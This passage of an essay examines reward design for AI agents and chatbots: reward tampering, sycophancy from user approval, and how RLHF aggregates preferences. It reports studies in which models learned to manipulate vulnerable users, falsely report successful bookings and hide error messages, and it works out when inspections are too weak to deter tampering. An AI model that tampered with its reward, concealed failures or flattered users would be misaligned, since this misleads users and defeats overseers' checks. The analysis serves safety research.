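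Silver and Sutton, who made the proposal, have both since started organisations to build agents of this sort. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026) reports his view that developing agents inside simulations will help with safety, because researchers can watch how they treat others, including less intelligent beings. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports their view that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. That is a good reason to keep correcting a reward after deployment, but it also limits how much good behaviour in a simulation can reassure us.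 Neither statement explains how to stop an agent from interfering with the correction.

### How tampering works

Putting the tracker in a paint shaker is sensor tampering, in which an agent changes a measurement without changing what it is supposed to track. Several links connect a user's fitness to the agent's reward. The user walks, the tracker moves, the device counts the movements as steps, a server stores the count, and a program turns it into a reward. Persuading the user to walk affects every link, while using the paint shaker affects only the tracker and what comes after it. An agent could also change the reward by editing the record on the server, without moving the tracker at all.

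Moving the sensor closer to the person removes some of these opportunities for tampering, but none of the available sensors measures welfare directly. Hibbard's recogniser has no tracker to steal, but the machine could still manipulate the person's face, voice or, as in his later example, brain.

Adding sensors helps against cheap tricks. A tracker on a paint shaker records steps without a pulse or a change of location, so a program that compares the three would reject the reading. The agent would then have to forge all three consistently. Inspections help too, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how good they must be. Suppose that honest coaching earns 10,000 steps a day and the shaker earns 100,000. If an inspector catches the agent, it gets nothing for the steps and loses 50,000 as a penalty. With a probability $p$ of being caught, tampering pays when

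$$100{,}000\,(1-p) - 50{,}000\,p > 10{,}000,$$

that is, whenever $p$ is below 0.6. An inspector who catches four cheats in ten, a respectable rate for most auditors, would teach the agent to cheat. The agent can also lower $p$ by learning when inspections happen. A designer could instead stop counting at 10,000 steps, which removes the attraction of the other 90,000, though the shaker may still be easier than persuading someone to go out in the rain.

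It is less clear whether an agent will tamper as soon as it can. In the discussion of his essay, Byrnes described an agent that receives a reward whenever somebody presses a button on a wall. He expects it to want the button pressed, and to seize the button if it can. He doesn't think it would necessarily cut into the wall and join the wires, even if it understood the wiring, because it has never been rewarded for doing so and may regard a broken button as a loss. A commenter thought this was too fragile to rely on, since a slightly more intelligent agent might come to care about the wire. The disagreement matters for every reward of this kind. An agent trained on exam results might come to care about its pupil's Spanish, the exam, or the entry in the school's database, and its behavior would look the same in all three cases until it had a chance to change one without the others.

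Better sensors would not prevent forced exercise, because every sensor in that case is already accurate. The reward leaves out the user's freedom, so the agent has no reason to respect it.

### What a fixed reward can contain

A designer could keep adding things the reward left out, such as freedom, friendships and the neighbours' sleep. But Marklund and colleagues argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a safe fixed reward for a very capable agent would need an impractically large number of bits. If they are right, the designer may never be able to finish adding to it in practice.

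A local reward might contain little information about what the user wants. If the network in Byrnes's reading of the proposal stores 100 coefficients at 10 bits each, they carry at most 1,000 bits of it. A rating from 1 to 10 every day for a year adds about 1,200 more. The reward could still be safe, because the amount of information needed depends on the environment and on what the agent can do in it. But an agent able to rearrange a city could affect far more things than 2,200 bits can describe.

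Hibbard's wired-in recogniser is a fixed reward, so the argument applies to it directly. Silver and Sutton's proposal seems to fall outside the argument because its weights change, unless the agent's real objective is recorded satisfaction. That objective would stay the same while the weights changed, so the argument would apply to it. Correction avoids the argument only if people can keep telling the agent things it did not know about their preferences, and the agent doesn't interfere with what they say.

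The paper also has a more encouraging result, that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can be both safe and valuable. This fits the fitness coach fairly well. A coach that can only send messages could earn its reward from heart rate and sleep for years and do its user a lot of good. If the agent could also hire people, move money and control the door locks, the same reward could lead to Byrnes's treadmill. For a fixed proxy, the designer may gain more safety by restricting what the agent can do than by refining the formula.

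### People without a sensor

Even an honest and well-behaved coach learns only about its user. The user's heart rate carries no information about the neighbour downstairs who wakes at five when the skipping starts, or the swimmers who can't get a lane because the coach has booked them all. In the terms of the difference reward, the designer has treated the user as the only person the agent affects.

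Giving everyone their own agent does not solve this. Suppose each agent can take an action that raises its user's welfare by 1 and lowers that of ten other people by 0.5 each. The action lowers humanity's total welfare by 4, but the agent's reward goes up. If every agent takes it and the harm spreads evenly, each person gains 1 from their own agent and loses 5 from other people's agents, a net loss of 4.

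The users' dissatisfaction would not correct the rewards. If one user's agent stopped, that user would lose the gain of 1 and still suffer the loss of 5. Each user's network adjusts the reward to raise that user's satisfaction, so even when working properly it would learn to keep the action. The agents in the bar experiment made the same mistake when each received a share of its own night's reward.

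Some of the signals on Silver and Sutton's list do cover other people. Carbon dioxide levels affect everyone, and economic indicators describe whole countries. An agent that received them would have some reason to consider people beyond its user, but it would again have to detect its own small effect on a number that everyone else also affects. Hibbard's alternative was to put sensors near everyone, which would require constant surveillance of the whole population and would still miss people not yet born.

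## Can each user's approval stand in for the total?

Companies that run chatbots already receive a local signal without extra sensors, because users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. One might hope that an AI that pleases each of its users will also make each of them better off, and so raise the total.

Suppose the AI gives answer $x$ to user $i$. The answer changes aggregate welfare by

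$$\Delta W(x) = \Delta w_i(x) + \sum_{j \neq i} \Delta w_j(x),$$

where the first term is the effect on the user and the second is the effect on everybody else. The AI's reward is the user's approval, $a_i(x)$. For this to stand in for the total, users must approve more of the answers that do them more good, and the effects on other people must be small enough to ignore.

If both assumptions held, nobody would need to settle how much Ann's gains count against Bo's. Ann's answer wouldn't affect Bo, so an AI that gave each of them the best available answer would maximise the weighted sum of their welfare for any positive weights. Approval would only have to rank each person's possible answers correctly, not measure how much either of them gained.

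For many tasks, each user's approval probably can stand in for the total. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it immediately, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Approval is a more doubtful stand-in when the task is advice about people's lives, where the results take longer to appear.

### What users reward

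OpenAI published that account after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The company trains such models on several reward signals at once, and for the April 2025 update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version reached all users on Friday 25 April. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

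OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings have a share $\beta$ of the total weight, the candid answer wins when

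$$8(1-\beta) + 5\beta > 5(1-\beta) + 9\beta,$$

that is, when $\beta$ is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. At 40 per cent the model learns to be candid, and at 45 per cent it learns to flatter.

Before the launch, the company tested the new version on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which answers they preferred and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company decided to trust the users. Approval was therefore used in both training and testing, so neither was likely to reveal a flaw in approval as a measure. Because the company had changed several things at once, we can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

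Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effects of sycophancy directly, after first measuring how common it is. Eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did on average. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases.

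They then had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns, randomly assigning each person to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make other repairs. The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated its answers higher, by about 9 per cent in the two experiments reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

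These results show that people approve of answers that make them surer of themselves. It is less certain whether such answers harm them. In the real conflicts, nobody had heard the other side, and some participants may well have been right. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, but did not check whether they later apologised or were happier for it. If repairing a quarrel is usually good for both people, the experiments are evidence against using approval to measure welfare. But a pleasant conversation also counts for something if welfare means felt happiness.

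Ratings follow a similar pattern in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, searched 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for exchanges that could leave people less able to judge or act for themselves. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or passed a firm moral verdict on someone it knew only from the user's description. In others, it wrote an entire personal message that the user appeared to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were considerably more common in conversations about relationships or lifestyle. Users rated conversations higher when they had more of this potential for harm.

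That is a correlation with innocent explanations. A user who dreads writing to an estranged brother may rate Claude highly because the letter was good. The low rate of severe cases is reassuring for any one user, though at a rate just below one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have tens of thousands of them daily. But the riskier conversations scored higher, and we would expect them to score lower if ratings were a good guide to users' welfare.

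### Does the advice help?

To find out whether advice improves people's lives, researchers have to ask them again later. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, using a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Participants were randomly assigned to talk for 20 minutes with one of eight versions of GPT-4o that gave advice about health, careers or relationships, or to a control group that chatted with GPT-4o about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of them answered follow-up questions.

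In the advice groups, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent in the hobby group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62 per cent followed it. On a well-being score combining ten questionnaires, people who had received personal advice scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group immediately after the conversation. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any lasting advantage over a chat about hobbies was probably very small.

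People who followed the advice reported feeling better than people who did not, but this was just as true in the hobby group. People who act on suggestions may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being more willing to change their lives.

The trial suggests that users can follow advice at high rates even when the benefit is close to zero. This matters because a company might reasonably treat followed advice as a sign of success, since acting on an answer shows more confidence in it than pressing a button. The safety results were somewhat reassuring. The researchers' filter flagged very few of the chatbot's messages, and after checking them the researchers judged 0.09 per cent of all messages potentially harmful. Rates of worsening depression and anxiety were similar in every group. But because the filter blocked those messages and everybody talked to a chatbot only once, the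 trial can't show what months of unfiltered advice would do. It also can't show whether either conversation was better than none, since every group used a chatbot.

### Training against the thumb

So far, the people giving approval were responding to models that had mostly learned from other signals. Training a model on approval itself reinforces whatever behavior raises approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this in simulation. They had a small, already safety-trained language model talk to simulated users, and repeatedly retrained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

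In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about behaviour such as drug use or theft, and approved when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to do so. This is unsurprising when every user rewards encouragement, so the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users respond that way. The model learned to recognise those users from the information it had about them, and encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice.

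This follows from the same separation between users that made weights unnecessary. If each answer is rewarded only by the approval of the person who receives it, the model does best by giving each person whatever that person rewards. An average over all users will hardly reveal the problem. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the model trained with users of whom 2 per cent were vulnerable, its scores were no different from before the training. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data.

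Language models played all the users in the experiment, and nobody knows how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. The researchers reply that a small minority is enough. That seems right within their experiment, but it depends on whether training can identify those people from millions of ordinary conversations, in which most of those people will have asked about something else.

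### When the rater sees only part of what happened

A user may rate an answer wrongly even when they know what is good for them, because they can't see everything the AI did. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the tool and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers had a second AI remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of their trips.

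Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a general result about this. Let $G(s)$ be the true value to the user of a course of events $s$. The user sees only part of $s$, imagines the courses of events that could lie behind it, and gives a score equal to their average value, weighted by how likely the user thinks each one is. Call this apparent value $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$. If $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are the averages of the true and apparent values under a given policy, then

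$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^{+} - \bar E^{-},$$

where $\bar E^{+}$ is the average amount by which the user overestimates what happened and $\bar E^{-}$ is the average amount by which they underestimate it.

Training on the user's feedback finds the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. If this policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and its $J$ is lower, so the gap between them is wider than the best policy's. Under the equation, the gap can widen in only two ways. The user can overestimate more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimate less. They call the second case overjustification when the AI gives up real value to achieve it. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the user sees.

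The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Doing nothing is worth 0, and the installation succeeds half the time. An attempt that shows errors is then worth (6 − 4)/2 = 1 on average, and one that hides them is worth (6 − 6)/2 = 0.

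When the user sees no message, the assistant may have hidden a failure or done nothing. If the user thinks a hidden failure has probability $q$, they score the silence at $-6q$. Hiding errors therefore earns an average score of $(6 - 6q)/2$, which beats the open attempt's score of 1 whenever $q$ is below 2/3. Even a user who suspects concealment half the time would teach the assistant to conceal.

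A more suspicious user creates a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, so a suspicious user assumes the assistant skipped it. The assistant learns to print a long log that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

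A designer who knew what users believe when they see each kind of output could correct for those beliefs. In four toy cases where ordinary training failed, this correction produced the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the user's feedback didn't contain the missing information. A designer would rarely know one user's beliefs that precisely, let alone those of millions.

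The same reasoning seems to apply to consequences that haven't happened yet. Someone who rates advice about their marriage five minutes after reading it doesn't know how the marriage will turn out. Their rating can only reflect a guess, so an AI can earn approval by making that guess more optimistic. This can happen even if nobody hides an error message, because the user is always partly uninformed when they give the rating.

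### People outside the conversation

Even if users could foresee every effect of an answer on their own lives and rated it accordingly, the reward would still leave out the effects on everyone else. Each conflict that Cheng and colleagues' participants discussed involved another person, who might have received an apology but could not rate the answer. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. The firm verdicts on absent people in Sharma and colleagues' study raise the same problem, since a user who ends a friendship because Claude condemned the friend may be satisfied with the conversation.

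Other effects are spread over so many people that no single person would notice them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a literature review by researchers at Google, discusses what may happen to shared knowledge when people get answers in private. Much of a society's knowledge builds up as a by-product of people learning things and writing them down. If a chatbot spares them the effort, they may learn less and contribute less for others to use.

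An invented case shows how approval would miss this. Asking a chatbot a technical question takes ten minutes less than asking on a public forum, but a public answer would later have saved fifty other people one minute each. Every user who switches to the chatbot saves ten minutes and has reason to press thumbs-up, while other people lose fifty minutes in total. The chatbot could make up for the loss by answering those fifty people just as well, but only if it can keep doing so as the public answers it learns from become scarcer. Denton and colleagues present the decline of shared knowledge as something researchers speculate about.

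They describe the evidence as stronger for creative work, where AI can lead people towards the same ideas and ways of expressing them. A chatbot might help each of a hundred writers produce a better story while making the hundred stories more alike. Even if each writer rated their own story accurately, the ratings would not show the loss of variety, because similarity is a property of the whole collection.

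A designer can therefore safely assume that effects on others are small when a user wants a spreadsheet formula, but that assumption is doubtful when the user wants advice about a family quarrel. The total size of these effects is unknown. Cheng and colleagues asked participants about their intentions but did not interview the people those participants had quarrelled with. Without data from the people affected, a designer can't tell whether the harm to them is much smaller than the users' gain or larger than it.

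### Rewarding what happens later

One response is to keep asking users, but to ask later and about their lives. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every company offering a language model include at least one mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether to turn it on. The researchers would keep ordinary approval for coding, summarising and similar work.

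Their design specifies three things that training on approval settles by default. It measures success over days or weeks, through outcomes such as reduced regret, clearer thinking and progress towards the user's goals. It adds limits on harm to other people and to shared knowledge, instead of counting only the current user's satisfaction. It also lets the user choose whether the AI acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through, or a coach that challenges them. A coach that disagrees has to give a short reason based on the user's goals or on evidence, and the user can overrule it.

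Anderson and colleagues use the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest likes them. "They're probably just busy" is a good answer once. After hearing it for several weeks, the person may have avoided an honest look at the situation, even though no single answer was bad enough to earn a low rating. The researchers suggest three ways to reward an AI for doing better. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping a person live with uncertainty. The most demanding is to wait to see how things turned out and reward whole conversations that ended in less regret. A middle option is to train a model to predict the outcome from an unfinished conversation and use its predictions as rewards along the way.

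The method for adding such rewards without changing the goal is called potential-based shaping. If $\Phi$ is the predicted outcome before a reply and $\Phi'$ the prediction after it, the AI receives an extra reward of

$$\gamma\Phi' - \Phi.$$

With $\gamma$ close to 1, a reply that raises the predicted outcome from 5 to 5.4 earns about 0.4 immediately. Over a whole conversation, these extra rewards cancel except for the first and last predictions. If the last prediction is fixed at zero and the AI is still rewarded for the real outcome at the end, the best policy stays the same. But a company that saved money by rewarding only the prediction would be training its AI to produce conversations that another model predicts will turn out well.

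A serious objection to follow-up surveys is that they take a lot of time and people. Luettgau and colleagues found that giving the chatbot personal information about users raised their later well-being by 0.05 on the combined score, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.08. They needed about 2,000 people and a wait of two to three weeks to answer this one question about one design choice, whereas users give huge numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings every day. Follow-up surveys also miss the people who don't reply, who may be the ones doing badly, and a company that tracks how its users' lives are going holds very sensitive data about them. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is hard and want it to be minimal and voluntary. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which affects people's lives in the long run without anyone checking how.

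Critics may also call the proposal paternalistic, since somebody has to decide which outcomes count as a good life. The researchers respond that users can choose a mode and overrule the AI, though they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. The right to overrule may also conflict with the reward. If the AI earns more reward when users follow its plan, it could learn to make them feel foolish for refusing. A designer would have to make sure that the AI gained nothing from discouraging refusals.

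Waiting doesn't remove sycophancy either. The AI would learn to reduce regret, among other outcomes, and people regret a quarrel less if they are convinced they were right. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers make people more convinced of this. If that effect lasts, an AI could earn a good score weeks later by flattering the user today. An outcome that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether two sisters are speaking again, would be harder to fake, but it is harder to collect and isn't always what the user should want.

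Anderson and colleagues argue for this kind of training but report no model trained this way, so they have no results to answer these objections with. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the withdrawn update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and was revising its methods to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That was only a plan. Long-term satisfaction is also still the user's own approval, though by then the user has seen more of the consequences.

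## Can average welfare be inferred from many people's comparisons?

A thumbs-up reflects one person's opinion of one answer. A company can instead ask many people to compare answers and estimate from their choices which answer has the highest average utility. Such an estimate could cover people who never use the AI. If it weighted everyone equally, it would rank answers by aggregate welfare, at least if welfare means getting what one wants. The standard method for learning from comparisons is RLHF.

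### From choices to scores

RLHF starts with a language model that can already answer questions. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the company fits a reward model $r$, which gives every answer a score. The fitting relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which an annotator prefers answer $x$ to answer $y$ with probability

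$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 4 gives 98 per cent. The company looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which means minimising

$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))}\right).$$

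A comparison adds almost nothing to this sum when the winner's score is much higher than the loser's, and a lot when the winner's score is lower.

The language model then learns by reinforcement, with $r$ as its reward and a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case described by Halpern and colleagues, the trained model gives answer $x$ with a probability proportional to $\pi_0(x)\,e^{\kappa r(x)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability and $\kappa$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer $x$ to $y$, so that $x$ scores about 0.4 higher, and the original model gives the two answers equally often. With $\kappa = 1$, the trained model chooses $x$ over $y$ 60 per cent of the time, and with $\kappa = 10$ it does so 98 per cent of the time.

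### The imaginary user

The Bradley-Terry formula is a reasonable description of one person whose choices are slightly random, but RLHF applies it to many people's choices together. If annotators want different things, one set of scores can't describe them all, and the fitting procedure treats their disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the fitted scores represent a "mythical user" whose utilities best explain everybody's choices.

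Halpern and colleagues show how this imaginary user ranks answers. If the company had unlimited comparisons and could give each answer any score, the best-fitting scores would satisfy

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big].$$

The left side is the share of comparisons that $y$ wins against a randomly drawn rival $z$, and the right side is the share that the fitted scores predict. The right side increases with $r(y)$, so an answer that wins more often gets a higher score. The voting rule that ranks options by their share of wins is called the Borda count.

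Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which this ranking puts the worst option on top. Three equally large groups have these utilities for summaries of different lengths:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
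| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but two of the three groups prefer it to the short one, and two prefer it to the long one. It wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with each, so RLHF scores it highest. A designer may sometimes want such a compromise, because the Borda count tends to avoid answers that a large group strongly dislikes. But RLHF favours the wrong summary here if the designer wants the highest average utility.

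An answer's Borda count also depends on which other answers it is compared with. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, increasing a third answer's share of the candidates from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the ranking of the other two, although nobody's preferences have changed. To test how common this is, they took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated the utilities of different political groups from their answers. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking in 306 questions and the top choice in 136. Language models make the problem worse by producing many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding near-copies can change the fitted scores, even though the number of copies is unrelated to what people want.

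### Two towns with the same data

More comparisons cannot fix this. Suppose a company must decide whether its chatbot should decorate answers with emoji, and call the decorated answer $x$ and the plain one $y$. Person $i$ has a utility between 0 and 1 for each and chooses $x$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i(x) - u_i(y))\big).$$

The number $\beta$, known as the temperature, sets how consistently people choose. With $\beta = 8$, someone who prefers $x$ by 0.05 picks it 60 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers it by 0.22 picks it 85 per cent of the time. Someone who prefers $y$ by 1 picks $x$ about three times in 10,000.

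In the invented town of Calder, everybody prefers emoji by 0.05. In Denby, 70 per cent of people prefer emoji by 0.22, with utilities of 0.22 and 0. The other 30 per cent use software that reads answers aloud and describes every emoji, so they have a utility of 0 for the decorated answer and 1 for the plain one. The shares choosing emoji are

$$\text{Calder: } \sigma(0.4) \approx 59.9\%, \qquad \text{Denby: } 0.7\,\sigma(1.76) + 0.3\,\sigma(-8) \approx 59.7\%,$$

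and a preference of 0.222 instead of 0.22 would make them practically identical. The average differences in utility are

$$\text{Calder: } +0.05, \qquad \text{Denby: } 0.7 \times 0.22 - 0.3 \times 1 = -0.146.$$

Emoji are better on average in Calder and worse in Denby, but RLHF gives the imaginary user the same preference for emoji in both towns, about 0.05. That value is right for Calder but has the wrong sign for Denby.

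Average utility therefore cannot be determined (is non-identifiable) from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Comparisons are anonymous when the company doesn't know which choices came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues prove that average utility is non-identifiable whenever there are at least two options and at least two types of user, for any continuous formula linking utilities to choices.

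This problem is separate from Arrow's theorem, which concerns only rankings. One person's choices contain some information about strength of preference, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Pooling choices destroys that information, because a 60 per cent share can come from many hesitant people or from two determined camps. The example also gives everyone the same $\beta$, which assumes a common unit that real comparisons lack. If Denby's minority were just more decisive than their neighbours, they could choose plain text very consistently without having more at stake.

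*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) explains the error as unequal weighting. Under simplifying assumptions about the options, RLHF weights each person in proportion to the randomness of their choices, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. People who care more choose less randomly, so those who care most have the least influence per head. For the emoji question, the weight is about 0.125 for someone in Denby's majority and 0.0003 for someone in the minority.

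Annotators may also reward flattery, as users do. But as the example of the two towns shows, the inferred average can be wrong even when every choice reflects the annotator's real interests.

### How bad can the loss be?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 4 means that in some population the method delivers only a quarter of what was possible. They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

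$$d(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. For $\beta = 8$ this is about 4.0.

Their proof relies on a population choosing among, say, 100 possible answers. About 3.85 per cent of people have a utility of 1 for one special answer and 0 for the rest, while everybody else has 0 for the special answer and 0.01 for each of the others. With $\beta = 8$, people split evenly over every pair, so the company's data look like coin tosses and it can find the special answer only by luck. But that answer's average utility is about 0.038, four times that of any other.

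RLHF can do much worse than this minimum. Without the penalty that keeps the AI near its original behaviour, its distortion is at most $d(\beta)^2$, or about 16 in the example, and for large $\beta$ it can be about twice $d(\beta)$. With the penalty, its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$. To see why, suppose that 998 people in every 1,000 have a utility of 1 for answer $c$, 0.125 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, and that the other two have 1 for $b$ and 0 for both $a$ and $c$. The average utility is about 0.125 for $a$ and only 0.002 for $b$. But $b$ beats $c$ in about 23 of every 10,000 comparisons, while $a$ beats $c$ in only 19. If nearly all the comparisons involve $c$, the fitted scores put $b$ above $a$. This does no harm if the AI can give answer $c$. But if the original model almost never writes $c$, and the penalty holds the AI close to that model, the AI has to choose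 between $a$ and $b$. It chooses $b$, which has about a sixtieth of the average utility of $a$.

If the company also selects the pairs in certain correlated ways, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. Some of these results also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting the same formula to users' votes.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative method, looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in people's comparisons, instead of giving answers scores. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single answer qualifies, so the method mixes them. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds $d(\beta)$, with or without the penalty, which is the best guarantee any method can offer when each person makes one comparison. The policy it finds wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy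 with the highest average utility, and it could not win that often if its own average utility were more than $d(\beta)$ times lower. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, the method would take into account that 73 per cent of people choose $a$ over $b$.

In Denby, Nash learning still chooses emoji, because emoji win 60 per cent of the comparisons. This gives an average utility of 0.154, while plain text would give 0.3, about 1.9 times as much. The guarantee limits how much average utility such mistakes can lose but doesn't prevent them. Gölz and colleagues think the limit is reasonable. If people pick their worst option over their best 1 per cent of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the distortion is at most 2.34.

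These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower in real populations. Gölz and colleagues also leave open how large RLHF's distortion is when annotators compare answers from the same model that training starts from. That condition would rule out their exponential example.

### What would tell the towns apart?

A company could tell Calder from Denby if it recorded more than anonymous choices. In the table below, each person answers the emoji question twice, independently. The response times come from a standard model of decision-making and are in arbitrary units.

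| What the company records | Calder | Denby |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing emoji | 60% | 60% |
| Share who change their answer when asked again | 48% | 18% |
| Average time taken by people who choose emoji | 15.8 | 12.8 |
| Average time taken by people who choose plain text | 15.8 | 6.3 |

**Linking answers from the same person.** *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows what can be learned by asking the same person a question twice. In both towns, two different people disagree about 48 per cent of the time. In Calder, one person's two answers differ just as often, so the disagreement is all hesitation. In Denby, one person's two answers differ far less often, and the gap between the two rates measures how much of the disagreement is lasting. Repeating a forced choice doesn't reveal whether people would rather have chosen neither answer, but letting them abstain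 does. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data they generated to match the theory.

Even if we know that people disagree persistently, we still need a way to estimate average welfare. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same annotator to estimate how much preferences vary, and add a correction to the usual formula. In a small simulation, this moved the trained policy towards the one with the highest average. But the correction is an approximation for moderate differences between people, and with Denby's true figures it gives an impossible result, that 119 per cent of people choose emoji.

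They also found a method that is exactly right in the limit, provided that somebody from every type of user judges every pair. It uses only the cases in which all of them agree. A person's odds of choosing $x$ over $y$ are $e^{\beta(u(x)-u(y))}$, so multiplying several people's odds adds up their differences in utility. The odds that a unanimous group has chosen $x$ can therefore be used to recover the sum that the designer wants. They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, a small language model, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short and medium texts. The method's reward model agreed with the true average in 93.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 89.6 per cent for ordinary training on anonymous labels. When they trained the language model directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model, the method raised agreement from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent.

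This method discards a great deal of data. If seven people from Denby's majority and three from its minority judged the emoji question together, they would be unanimous about 1.5 times in a million. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no direct method of this kind can use the disagreements and still be exactly right in the limit of unlimited data. They suggest that fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results may be more practical, though this takes more training and storage and requires the company to know each person's type.

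Even complete records for each person measure strong preferences poorly, because very strong preferences all produce nearly the same choices. If Denby's minority preferred plain text by 0.5 instead of 1, they would still choose it 98 per cent of the time, but emoji would be very slightly better on average. The company would need many choices from each person, or comparisons with intermediate options, to detect the difference.

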